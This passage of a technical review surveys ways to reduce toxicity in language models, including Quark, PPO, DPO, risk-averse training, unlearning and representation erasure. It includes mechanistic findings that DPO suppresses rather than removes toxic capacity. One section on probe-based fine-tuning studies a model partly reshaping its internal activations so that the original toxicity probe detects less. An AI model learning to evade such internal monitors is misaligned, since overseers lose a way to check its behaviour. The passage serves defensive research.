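Take the earlier example of a toxic word with probability 0.2 and neutral words A and B with 0.5 and 0.3, and let each text be one word long. The toxic word then fills the lowest quantile. If the best quantile contains A and B in their usual ratio of 5 to 3, the objective is highest when each word has the probability

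$$p(w)=\frac{f(w)+\beta\,p_0(w)}{1+\beta}$$

where $f(w)$ is the word's frequency in the best quantile. This gives 0.0095 for the toxic word, 0.619 for A and 0.371 for B. The KL penalty mixes a small share of the original probabilities back in, so the toxic word keeps 1/21 of its original probability however long training lasts.

The same fraction applies after a hostile opening. The probability of a toxic word would fall from 0.9 to 0.043, provided the best quantile contains clean continuations of that opening. The reward objective with a KL penalty left it at 0.55 in the earlier calculation, but that calculation used a much larger $\beta$ of 0.5.

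Lu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the procedure to see which mattered. In the table, distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the length of the text, so a low value means repetitive output. Perplexity measures how badly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the generated text.

| Version of Quark | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
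|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.3 | 0.79 |
| New texts written with random markers | 0.286 | 0.109 | 12.4 | 0.80 |
| New texts written by the original model | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Best quantile only, no markers | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.2 | 0.73 |

Much of the gain comes from repeatedly sampling training texts from the model as it improves. When the original model generated all the training texts, toxicity probability was five times as high as with the full method.

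The KL penalty made little difference at this strength. Training on the worse quantiles did more to preserve ordinary language. Without them, the model was less toxic but lost almost half its variety. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of best-scoring texts.

Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can delete the markers for the worse quantiles before releasing the model, which makes toxic behaviour harder to trigger. Toxicity also fell during training for every marker, including the worst.

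### How PPO and DPO differ from Quark

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers commonly use with a KL-penalised reward. It limits how far each batch of texts can move the model. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used this form of the objective:

$$L=\min\bigl(\rho A,\;g(\varepsilon,A)\bigr),\qquad g(\varepsilon,A)=\begin{cases}(1+\varepsilon)A & A\ge 0\\(1-\varepsilon)A & A<0\end{cases}$$

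Here $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the text, and the advantage $A$ is the text's reward minus a baseline. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a toxic word with a probability of 0.2 has a negative advantage. Lowering the word's probability improves $L$ until the probability reaches 0.18, below which $L$ is flat. The model then has to write a new batch before the probability can fall much further. If the probability fell by the full 10% with each batch, it would drop below 0.01 after 29 batches.

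PPO responds to the size of a reward, so a text with a toxicity score of 0.9 causes a larger correction than one with 0.6. Quark treats the two alike if they fall in the same quantile. It also sorts texts into quantiles when all of them are harmless, so a difference between 0.01 and 0.02 can still decide which marker a text gets. DPO uses only the ranking of the two texts in a pair and, in its basic form, needs no new samples during training.

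The methods also differ in the computing resources they require. PPO usually trains a second network to predict rewards, which Lu and colleagues note often doubles the number of parameters to train. Faal and Schmitt avoided the second network by using the reward of the model's most probable continuation as the baseline. Quark does not use a second network either, but like PPO, it must keep generating and scoring text.

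### One benchmark, two sets of measurements

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists results for all three objectives on GPT-2 Large. Perplexity is again measured on generated text.

| Objective | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Origin of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
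| Original model | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | Apparently rerun |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Copied from Lu and colleagues |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Copied from Lu and colleagues |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 | Rerun |

The last column follows from *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author and the same four rows. According to its appendix, the PPO and Quark figures come from the 2022 paper, and the researchers trained the DPO model themselves. The appendix doesn't give a source for the original model's row, but the later researchers must have measured that model again, because Lu and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.520, more than twice the 0.254 in the table.

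Changes to Perspective probably explain much of this gap. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of a 2022 detoxification method, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Toxicity scores from 2022 therefore look too high when compared with new ones.

The choice of baseline affects how DPO and Quark rank. By the later researchers' figures, DPO lowered toxicity probability about tenfold, from 0.254 to 0.026. Quark's reduction is sevenfold against their new figure for the original model and fifteenfold against the old one. Even the old comparison is imperfect, because Lu and colleagues took the original model's scores from a 2021 paper and scored Quark in 2022. Quark's true reduction probably lies between the two estimates, so the table does not show that DPO works better than Quark.

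The comparison between PPO and Quark is more reliable because Lu and colleagues ran both. Toxicity was slightly lower with Quark than with PPO on RealToxicityPrompts. The difference was clearer on story-writing prompts, where toxicity probability was 0.018 with Quark, 0.048 with PPO and 0.610 with the original model.

In human ratings of toxicity, Quark kept its lead over the original model but not over PPO. Raters who compared single continuations of RealToxicityPrompts judged Quark's less toxic than the original model's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied, each judged less toxic in 12% of their comparisons, although Lu and colleagues write that Quark beat every baseline in these ratings.

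### What the gains cost

In the table, output from PPO and Quark has about half the perplexity of GPT-2's, and *TRACE Back from the Future* strikes out these low values as likely signs of repetitive text. But Lu and colleagues give the original model a perplexity of 11.31, not the table's 25.57, so the two groups must have calculated it differently. By Lu and colleagues' measure, Quark raised perplexity by 10% and PPO by 26%, and neither increase suggests that the text became repetitive.

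The evidence that DPO reduces variety is better, because the same researchers measured the model before and after training. Distinct-2 fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. Users who repeat a request to such a model get more similar answers, which matters for stories but hardly matters for factual questions. Quark and PPO lost less variety, with a distinct-2 of 0.80 compared with 0.85 for the original model in the 2022 measurements.

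Developers can get low toxicity without changing the objective. Yidou-Weng and colleagues left GPT-2's parameters unchanged and used a simpler statistical model to estimate, before each token, how toxic the rest of the text would be. They then lowered the probability of tokens likely to lead to toxic text. Toxicity probability was 0.015 and distinct-2 was 0.85, both better than with DPO, but perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8 and generation took 14% longer. They were testing their own method, but the DPO comparison uses the same test set-up.

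Lu and colleagues also tested Quark on repetition, where a program can identify the unwanted tokens exactly. Unlikelihood training alone worked better than Quark alone on this task. Repeated two-word sequences made up 69% of the output of a likelihood-trained model, 40% with Quark, 24% with unlikelihood training and 19% with both. Human raters also preferred the combination. These results show that a reward for the whole text can complement a token penalty.

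### Smaller gains in newer models

DPO also worked on Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, but less well than on GPT-2. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, it lowered toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.06 and distinct-2 from 0.86 to 0.74. Average ratings from an OpenAI model rose from 4.39 to 4.65 for non-toxicity and from 3.76 to 3.94 for fluency, but fell from 2.93 to 2.86 for diversity. Gemma's toxicity probability was close to GPT-2's before training, so a milder starting point cannot explain the smaller reduction. Gemma also lost about as much variety as GPT-2, making the tradeoff worse.

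Lower starting toxicity seems to limit the reduction for Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions about images. Yidou-Weng and colleagues had it write captions for hateful memes. Its maximum toxicity fell from 0.249 to 0.224 with an instruction to avoid toxic language, and to 0.188 with their method of adjusting token probabilities. Their method's reduction was 24%, compared with 61% on GPT-2. Captioning images differs from continuing a sentence from the web, and this experiment did not change the training objective, so it only indicates how much room for improvement a tuned model may leave.

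Part of the shrinkage comes from the metric. Perspective gives even harmless text a score above zero, and expected maximum toxicity is based on the highest of many such scores. After fine-tuning by Faal and Schmitt, only 0.5% of non-toxic prompts led to any toxic continuation, yet expected maximum toxicity was still 0.12. A model that starts at 0.25 can therefore fall by only about half, while one that starts at 0.64 can fall much further.

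### A reward that tolerates identity terms

Rewarding a model for low toxicity can teach it to avoid certain subjects as well as insults. Words such as "Muslim" or "Black" often appear in abusive comments in classifiers' training data, so classifiers may learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. If such a classifier supplies the reward, fine-tuning can push the model away from harmless sentences about these groups.

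Faal and Schmitt designed Reinforce-Detoxify to prevent this. Their reward model is a version of the language model BERT with 110 million parameters, trained on Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million rated comments. It learns six tasks at once. Two are to recognise toxic comments and name the type of toxicity, and the other four are to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that a comment mentions. The tasks share most of the network, which should help it represent the mention of a group separately from hostility towards that group. The reward uses only the toxicity output.

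They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty, automatically adjusting the penalty's strength by up to 1% per update to hold the KL divergence near 18. This target is generous, since it means the fine-tuned model gives its own texts about $e^{18}$, or 66 million, times the probability that the original model gave them (as a geometric mean). For a 20-token text, that is a factor of about 2.5 per token.

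Toxicity fell sharply. With 20 continuations per prompt, toxicity probability went from 0.70 to 0.04 on toxic prompts and from 0.23 to 0.005 on non-toxic ones. Ordinary further training on non-toxic text reached only 0.45 and 0.14. The researchers also tested prompts from BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia sentence openings about people and groups:

| Subject of the prompts | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
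|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

The original GPT-2 was more toxic after these neutral openings than after the non-toxic web prompts, and fine-tuning removed most of the differences between groups. But perplexity rose by a third on religion, the kind of subject the method was meant to protect.

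These results do not show that the identity tasks helped. The comparison models were the original GPT-2, the one trained further on clean text, and two that changed only the decoding. None used PPO with an ordinary toxicity classifier as the reward, so PPO alone could explain the improvement. The toxicity scores also do not show whether the model still writes about Muslims when given a prompt about them, because a continuation that changes the subject would score just as well.

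### Training on the worst outcomes

Most reward methods maximise an average, which can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one model writes ten texts, of which nine get a reward of 0 and one, a threat, gets −1. Another model writes ten slightly brusque texts that get −0.12 each. The averages are −0.10 and −0.12, so the objective favours the model that wrote the threat.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replaced the average with conditional value at risk, a measure of the worst outcomes:

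$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\mid R\le q_\alpha(R)\bigr]$$

The threshold $q_\alpha$ is the reward below which a share $\alpha$ of the texts falls. With $\alpha=0.1$, only the worst tenth of the texts counts. The first model then scores −1 and the second −0.12, so the preference switches to the second model.

In practice, the program generates a batch of $B$ texts and updates the model with only the $B_0$ that have the lowest rewards. Starting with a small $B_0$ would cause trouble, because the model would see many failures and few examples of a good answer to a difficult prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model already fine-tuned on non-toxic text, use whole batches for the first $i_0$ rounds and then shrink the selection steadily:

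$$B_0=B\max\bigl(\alpha,\;1-K(i-i_0)\bigr),\qquad K=\frac{1-\alpha}{\rho M-i_0}$$

Here $i$ is the current round, $M$ is the total number of rounds, and $\rho$ sets when the selection reaches its final size. With batches of 100 texts, $\alpha=0.2$, $i_0=10$ and $\rho M=50$, the program would use all 100 texts at round 10, 60 at round 30 and 20 from round 50 on.

Each batch mixes many prompts, so the worst texts tend to come from the most hostile prompts. Training therefore focuses on the prompts where maximizing average reward with a KL penalty leaves the most toxicity. This differs from lowering expected maximum toxicity, which is computed from the worst continuation of every prompt, including mild ones.

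Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to complete film reviews positively and continue Jigsaw comments and RealToxicityPrompts without toxicity. The researchers report that, on the reviews and Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 got higher rewards with the method than with ordinary reward training, and that the advantage was largest on the most negative or toxic prompts.

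The sample texts suggest that risk-averse training reduces coherence. Given a rude heading about a bad article, the ordinary reward-trained model agreed that the article was rubbish. The risk-averse model wrote that "support for Podcasts is not correct", then made a muddled remark about the title. Its reply is polite but has little to do with the prompt. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates why researchers need to measure relevance as well as toxicity.

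### Exposure bias and the imitation loss

*Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty, 2023) describes an objective that reduced toxicity without using any toxicity score in training. Its purpose was to correct exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During likelihood training, a model predicts each token from a prefix that a human wrote, but when it generates text, the prefix includes its own tokens. If one of those tokens is odd, the model may face a prefix unlike any in its training data, and further errors can follow.

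An older remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the human tokens in the prefix with the model's own predictions. Lin and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$L=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid\hat y_{<t})+\alpha\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The prefix $y_{<t}$ is the human text and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the version with replacements. Suppose the human text is "thank you for your patience" and the model predicted "the" in place of "your". The first term trains the model to predict "patience" after "thank you for the". The second term, the imitation loss, trains it to give each possible next word about the same probability there as it would after "thank you for your".

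For a text of $T$ tokens, the program draws the number of replacements at random between zero and $\beta T$ times the model's accuracy on that text, so the maximum rises with accuracy. With $\beta=0.5$ and an accuracy of 40%, a text of 100 tokens would get at most 20 replacements.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia articles with each objective. They then tested the models on 203 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that have toxicity scores below 0.5 but reliably lead language models to produce toxic text. Each model wrote ten continuations of 200 tokens per prompt. The toxicity figures are average Perspective scores, so they cannot be compared with expected maximum toxicity.

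| Objective | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.358 | 13.4 |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.359 | 14.3 |
| Accuracy-based sampling, no imitation loss | 0.356 | not reported |
| Accuracy-based sampling with imitation loss | 0.286 | 13.9 |

The complete method lowered toxicity by 20% and raised perplexity by 4%. On Wikipedia prompts, its output was about as similar to human writing as that of the likelihood model, and it was much less likely to fall into a loop when the prompt repeated a phrase. The drop in toxicity is useful for a method that doesn't use a classifier to identify toxic text, but it is far smaller than the reductions from PPO, Quark or DPO.

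Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced exposure bias. They say this reduction makes a model less likely to go along with a toxic context. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation, because both versions of sampling without the imitation loss also train the model on its own predictions, yet neither reduced toxicity. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models trained only on human prefixes can recover from their own mistakes.

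Another reason the imitation loss may work is that it trains the model to make nearly the same prediction when some words in the prefix change, so a single hostile word in a prompt may have less influence on what follows. It may also make the model less confident. In the researchers' translation experiments, the entropy of the next-token probabilities was 2.22 with the complete method and 1.79 with likelihood training. After a prompt that makes an obscenity very likely, a flatter distribution would move some of that probability to other words.

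Random stopping helps most if the hazard of toxicity rises along a text. It would rise if toxicity came mainly from accumulating errors, but the failure of scheduled sampling gives little reason to expect such a rise.

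## What changes inside a model trained to be less toxic

A model that writes fewer insults after training may have lost the ability to write them, or it may still have the ability but rarely use it. Toxicity scores can't distinguish these cases, because the output is equally polite in both. If the ability remains, an unusual prompt or further training for another purpose could bring the insults back. Random stopping doesn't change the model's parameters, so the question of whether the ability was lost applies only to training objectives.

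### Reading a network's activations

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 of them. Each of its 24 layers adds something to the list, and the final version determines the raw scores of all possible next tokens. A layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a few thousand neurons. Neuron $i$ has two fixed lists of parameters, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. If $x$ is the current list of activations, the neurons together add

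$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

The function $f$ passes on large positive inputs and turns most negative ones into numbers near zero. The key vector therefore determines how active the neuron is ($m_i$), and the value vector determines what the neuron adds.

A neuron changes the raw score of a word $w$ by about $m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $e_w$ is the list of numbers that represents the word. Suppose that $e_w\cdot v_i$ is 2 for an obscenity that would have a probability of 0.2 without the neuron. An activation of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.40, while an activation of 0.1 raises it only to 0.23. Training can therefore make the obscenity rarer by changing the value vector or by keeping the activation low. If training only keeps the activation low, the neuron would still promote the obscenity if something activated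 it.

To find such neurons, researchers train a probe to estimate from the activations whether the text is toxic. The probe usually multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers call the list of weights, $W$, a toxicity direction because moving the activations along it raises the estimate. They then look for value vectors with a high cosine similarity to $W$. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

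A probe shows only that the activations contain information about toxicity. To test whether a neuron affects the output, researchers change its activation and have the model generate text again. They can set the activation to zero, which switches the neuron off, or copy in the value from another model, which is called activation patching.

### DPO left the toxic vectors in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe for GPT-2 Medium on Jigsaw's rated comments that correctly classified 94% of the comments in a validation set. They selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and checked which words each promoted. One promoted mostly obscenities, another promoted "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and a third promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Subtracting a single toxic vector from the final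 activations lowered average toxicity on 1,199 difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations reduced its toxicity to 0.208. The parameters hardly changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, but the toxic neurons were less active.

Lee and colleagues traced this to an offset, a consistent shift in the activations that moves them away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. The offset comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but their neurons are mostly inactive, which in GPT-2 means that their activation is slightly below zero. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction, so the changes add to the offset. The researchers suspect that the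 KL penalty causes the model to make small changes to many vectors.

DPO also left toxic words among the model's likely next words. Before DPO, GPT-2's most likely next word after "So I'm starting to think she's full of" was an obscenity. After DPO, "it" ranked first, but the obscenity was still third. A small edit to the trained model returned its toxicity to about the original level.

### Toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect

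Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect comes from lower activation of toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO, then patched activations from each trained model into its original version for the 256 neurons most similar to the toxicity direction. They did the same for all the neurons that DPO had moved away from that direction, and separately for all those it had moved towards it. The table shows average Detoxify scores.

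| Model | Original | DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Neurons moving away patched | Neurons moving towards patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved away from the toxicity direction, and the others moved towards it. DPO's benefit is therefore the net effect of two opposing changes. Patching only the changes away from toxicity worked better than DPO in two of the four models.

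Yang and colleagues divide the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation is normally positive or negative. They report that DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away. But this pattern follows from how they chose the groups, so it shows where the reduction occurred without explaining how DPO produced it. If a neuron's value vector points towards toxicity and stays the same, the neuron can contribute less toxicity only if its activation falls. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and the value vector's similarity to the toxicity direction was practically zero.

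The revised account gives a different source for the reduction in toxicity, but it supports the conclusion that DPO leaves the model's capacity for toxic text largely intact. That conclusion may not apply to every training objective. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compared six methods of training on preferences in general.

The 2026 paper found that DPO often made it harder to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations, while PPO mostly left this unchanged.

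### Putting a probe into the training objective

If a probe can detect toxicity inside a model, developers could also train the model against that probe. The model might then learn to evade the probe without changing its behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two designs on a version of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model without safety training.

For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe scored the activations behind each reply. The researchers used the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the highest-scoring reply as the rejected one. For comparison, they also trained a model on pairs chosen with an ordinary text classifier.

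The penalty design adds the probe's estimate directly to the likelihood loss:

$$L=-\log p(x)+\lambda\,P_{\text{probe}}(\text{toxic}\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the average of the activations at layer 20, $\lambda$ is 1, and the probe stays fixed. The researchers trained on toxic comments with this loss to see whether a model could learn from such text without becoming more toxic.

After training, the researchers fitted fresh probes to the new activations. They measured the probes' accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random toxic reply a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

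| Training | Toxic replies before | After | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses the pairs | 23% | 11% | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 23% | 14% | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 23% | 15% | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 22% | 38% | 0.958 |
| The same with a penalty from one probe | 22% | 35% | 0.973 |
| The same with penalties from ten probes | 22% | 35% | 0.957 |

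The DPO design reduced toxicity, though less than the text classifier did. The penalty made almost no difference, since the gap between 38% and 35% is only three replies in a test of 100 prompts. It did make the original probe slightly less accurate, lowering its AUC from 0.974 to 0.942. A new probe still reached 0.973, so the model had kept the information but partly changed it into a form the original probe could not detect.

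Newly trained probes could detect toxicity after every kind of training, but they did so least well when a text classifier had chosen the DPO pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score rewards the model for keeping toxic and harmless text distinct internally. However, the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the texts, whichever tool chose them, so any such reward is indirect. Wehner and Fritz also trained each model only once, so the difference in detection may not recur.

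A fresh probe can separate the toxic replies that the model still writes from the harmless ones, but this does not prove that the model still prepares toxic text internally when it replies politely. Recognising toxic text is a separate ability from producing it, and a model that can recognise an insult probably needs some internal difference between toxic and harmless text. Wehner and Fritz say they cannot determine whether their DPO training removed toxic processing or only stopped it from reaching the output.

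### Objectives that aim at removal

Unlearning objectives are meant to remove an ability instead of making its use less likely. Developers have used them mainly on dangerous knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. One common method pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random vector and keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

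Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that an objective designed for facts lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. They replaced it with one that uses a separate probe for each of several layers:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i\in I}(h_i\cdot W_i)^2\Bigr]+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen layers, $h_i$ is the list of activations at layer $i$ after the last token of a toxic text, and $W_i$ is that layer's toxicity direction. The first term is zero when the activations are perpendicular to the toxicity direction at every chosen layer. Squaring the dot products makes training concentrate on the largest ones, since a dot product of 3 adds nine times as much to the loss as a dot product of 1. The retain term, with weight $\alpha$, preserves the activations for ordinary text.

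When the researchers applied this objective to nine layers in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, toxicity fell by 6–24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on one or two layers had almost no effect, but training on three or more usually helped. The new objective also replaced the random target with a probe direction, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from using more layers.

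Atil and colleagues chose separate probes because the toxicity directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They conclude that the representation of toxicity changes as text passes through the network. Low similarity is weak evidence, because probes can differ even within one layer. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes at the same layer on different comments and found an average similarity of only 0.25.

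The objective also did not work quite as intended inside the models. In Olmo3-7B, the loss at late layers rose sharply during training, and in Qwen2.5-7B it went above 80 at some late layers. Toxicity fell in both models even though some activations moved further along the directions that the training was supposed to suppress. Lower toxicity therefore does not prove that the unlearning removed its target.

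*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two networks against each other. A small classifier learns to tell toxic from non-toxic continuations using the language model's activations at each token. The language model is trained to make the classifier fail, while a KL penalty preserves the language model's predictions on non-toxic text. If the activations after a toxic beginning match those after a harmless one, the next-token probabilities must match too, because the model computes them from those activations.

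A method called REPO lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 0.513 to 0.206, compared with 0.224 for DPO. In Gemma-2B, toxicity fell from 0.486 to 0.215 with REPO and to 0.244 with DPO. In a sample text, REPO's changes were mostly in the later layers and at the toxic words, while DPO's were smaller and more spread out. When the researchers tried to restore the toxicity, REPO models stayed less toxic than DPO models in every test, though their toxicity still rose clearly in some. REPO therefore seems to remove more of the toxic behavior than DPO does, but not all of it.

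The strength of the classifier limits how much toxicity this training can remove. In GPT-2 Small, toxicity fell to 0.19 with a two-layer classifier and to 0.24 with a one-layer classifier. The weaker classifier presumably missed some of the information that leads to toxic text, so training did not push the language model to lose it.

### What a component can do and what it usually does

Experiments on single components can overstate their importance. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) multiplied the activations of toxic neurons by ten and toxicity rose quickly, so these neurons can cause toxic output. But when the researchers switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

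Their explanation is that other neurons can produce the same words. A value vector that normally promotes harmless words will promote obscenities if its neuron has a negative activation, and several such vectors can combine to replace a missing one. Duan and colleagues therefore removed a whole set of toxicity directions from every layer, and report that this reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

Amplifying a neuron shows what it does at ten times its normal strength, which may never occur in ordinary text. Switching it off is a better test of its normal role but can understate that role. A small drop in toxicity may mean that the neuron rarely contributes, or that other neurons take over when it is off.

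Whether a neuron counts as toxic also depends on the kind of toxicity. Yang and colleagues split the toxicity direction in GPT-2 Medium into three directions, which corresponded roughly to strong obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the value vectors pointed towards at least one of these and away from another. Suppressing such a neuron could, for example, reduce sexual language but make insults more likely.

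Developers cannot reliably choose which parts of a model to suppress by how strongly they respond to toxic prompts. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) looked for layers that responded differently to toxic and neutral prompts. They found them early in TinyLlama and late in Llama-3.2-3B, in both the attention and the neurons. Editing the neurons' parameters in those layers lowered the share of unsafe replies by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama. Editing only the attention raised that share by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Some components may respond to an insult because they help the model recognise it and answer politely, in which case suppressing them would make the replies worse.

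## What studies of text length and early stopping have found

No published study appears to have directly tested whether random stopping reduces toxicity, either under that name or as random truncation, a random length limit or stochastic termination. The closest evidence comes from studies of how toxicity varies with text length and from experiments with other rules for ending a text early.

### The experiment that is missing

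A direct test would compare random stopping with a fixed limit that allows the same average number of tokens. Without that comparison, any drop in toxicity could be due to shorter texts alone.

Researchers could compare stopping rules on a single set of texts, because stopping doesn't change the next-token probabilities. They could let a model write 200 tokens after each prompt, record where each text turned toxic, and then calculate what toxic text each rule would have let through. The table compares a limit of 86 tokens with random stopping that has a 1% chance of ending the text before each token.

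| Token at which the text turns toxic | Chance that the reader sees it, fixed limit | Chance that the reader sees it, coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 61% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% |
| 150 | 0% | 22% |

Averaging these chances over all the texts gives the toxicity rate under each rule. The difference may be small. At a constant hazard of 0.001, the expected rates are 8.0% under the coin rule and 8.2% under the limit rule, and researchers would need about 30,000 texts to have a good chance of detecting that difference. With provocative prompts and a hazard of 0.01, the expected difference is nine percentage points, and a few hundred texts would be enough.

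To find where a text turned toxic, researchers would have to score it after every complete word, because a single classifier score for the finished text would not show this. People would then have to check the places where the score first passed 0.5. Readers should also judge how much each cut damaged the text.

The test should include a base model, which has only had pretraining, and a fine-tuned one. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that in almost all settings, every text from the fine-tuned models ended on its own within the length limit. For base models, the limit cut off at most 4.3% of texts. A generous fixed limit therefore hardly affects a chatbot, while random stopping can cut off an answer of any length.

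### Conflicting results on length

In *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) trained a helper model on empathetic comments and used it to adjust another model's next-token probabilities. Their best version averaged 13.5 tokens per continuation and had a toxicity probability of 0.099, compared with 17.3 tokens and 0.133 for an earlier version of the same technique.

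The texts were 22% shorter and the toxicity probability 26% lower, so if every token carried the same risk of toxicity, length alone could explain most of the improvement. To check this, Lahnala and colleagues compared texts of the same length. Their version had a lower average toxicity score at every length except one token. They also found that average toxicity fell as texts got longer, up to the cap of 20 tokens. They attribute this decline to the prompts, which are meant to provoke toxic text but influence the model less as it moves away from them.

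Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, deliberately varied the length of the answers. They sent 20 requests for insults, such as an insult that uses alliteration, to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT and asked for different numbers of words. They scored the answers with Perspective.

| Requested length | Average toxicity | Highest toxicity | Average number of words |
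|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.892 | 20 |
| 100 words | 0.463 | 0.750 | 74 |
| 500 words | 0.382 | 0.674 | 528 |

Longer answers did not score higher for toxicity, although Zhang and colleagues had expected that length might affect it. They report similar findings for ten other prompts that had led to toxic answers and for ten random prompts. With so few prompts, the small difference between the first two rows means little, but the drop at 500 words is larger.

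*GLM-130B* (2022), a paper on a Chinese and English language model, reports the opposite pattern. The model wrote continuations of up to 128 tokens for RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective's score seemed to increase with sentence length. The paper therefore scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation, to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. It made this observation while describing its scoring method and did not run a controlled test of length.

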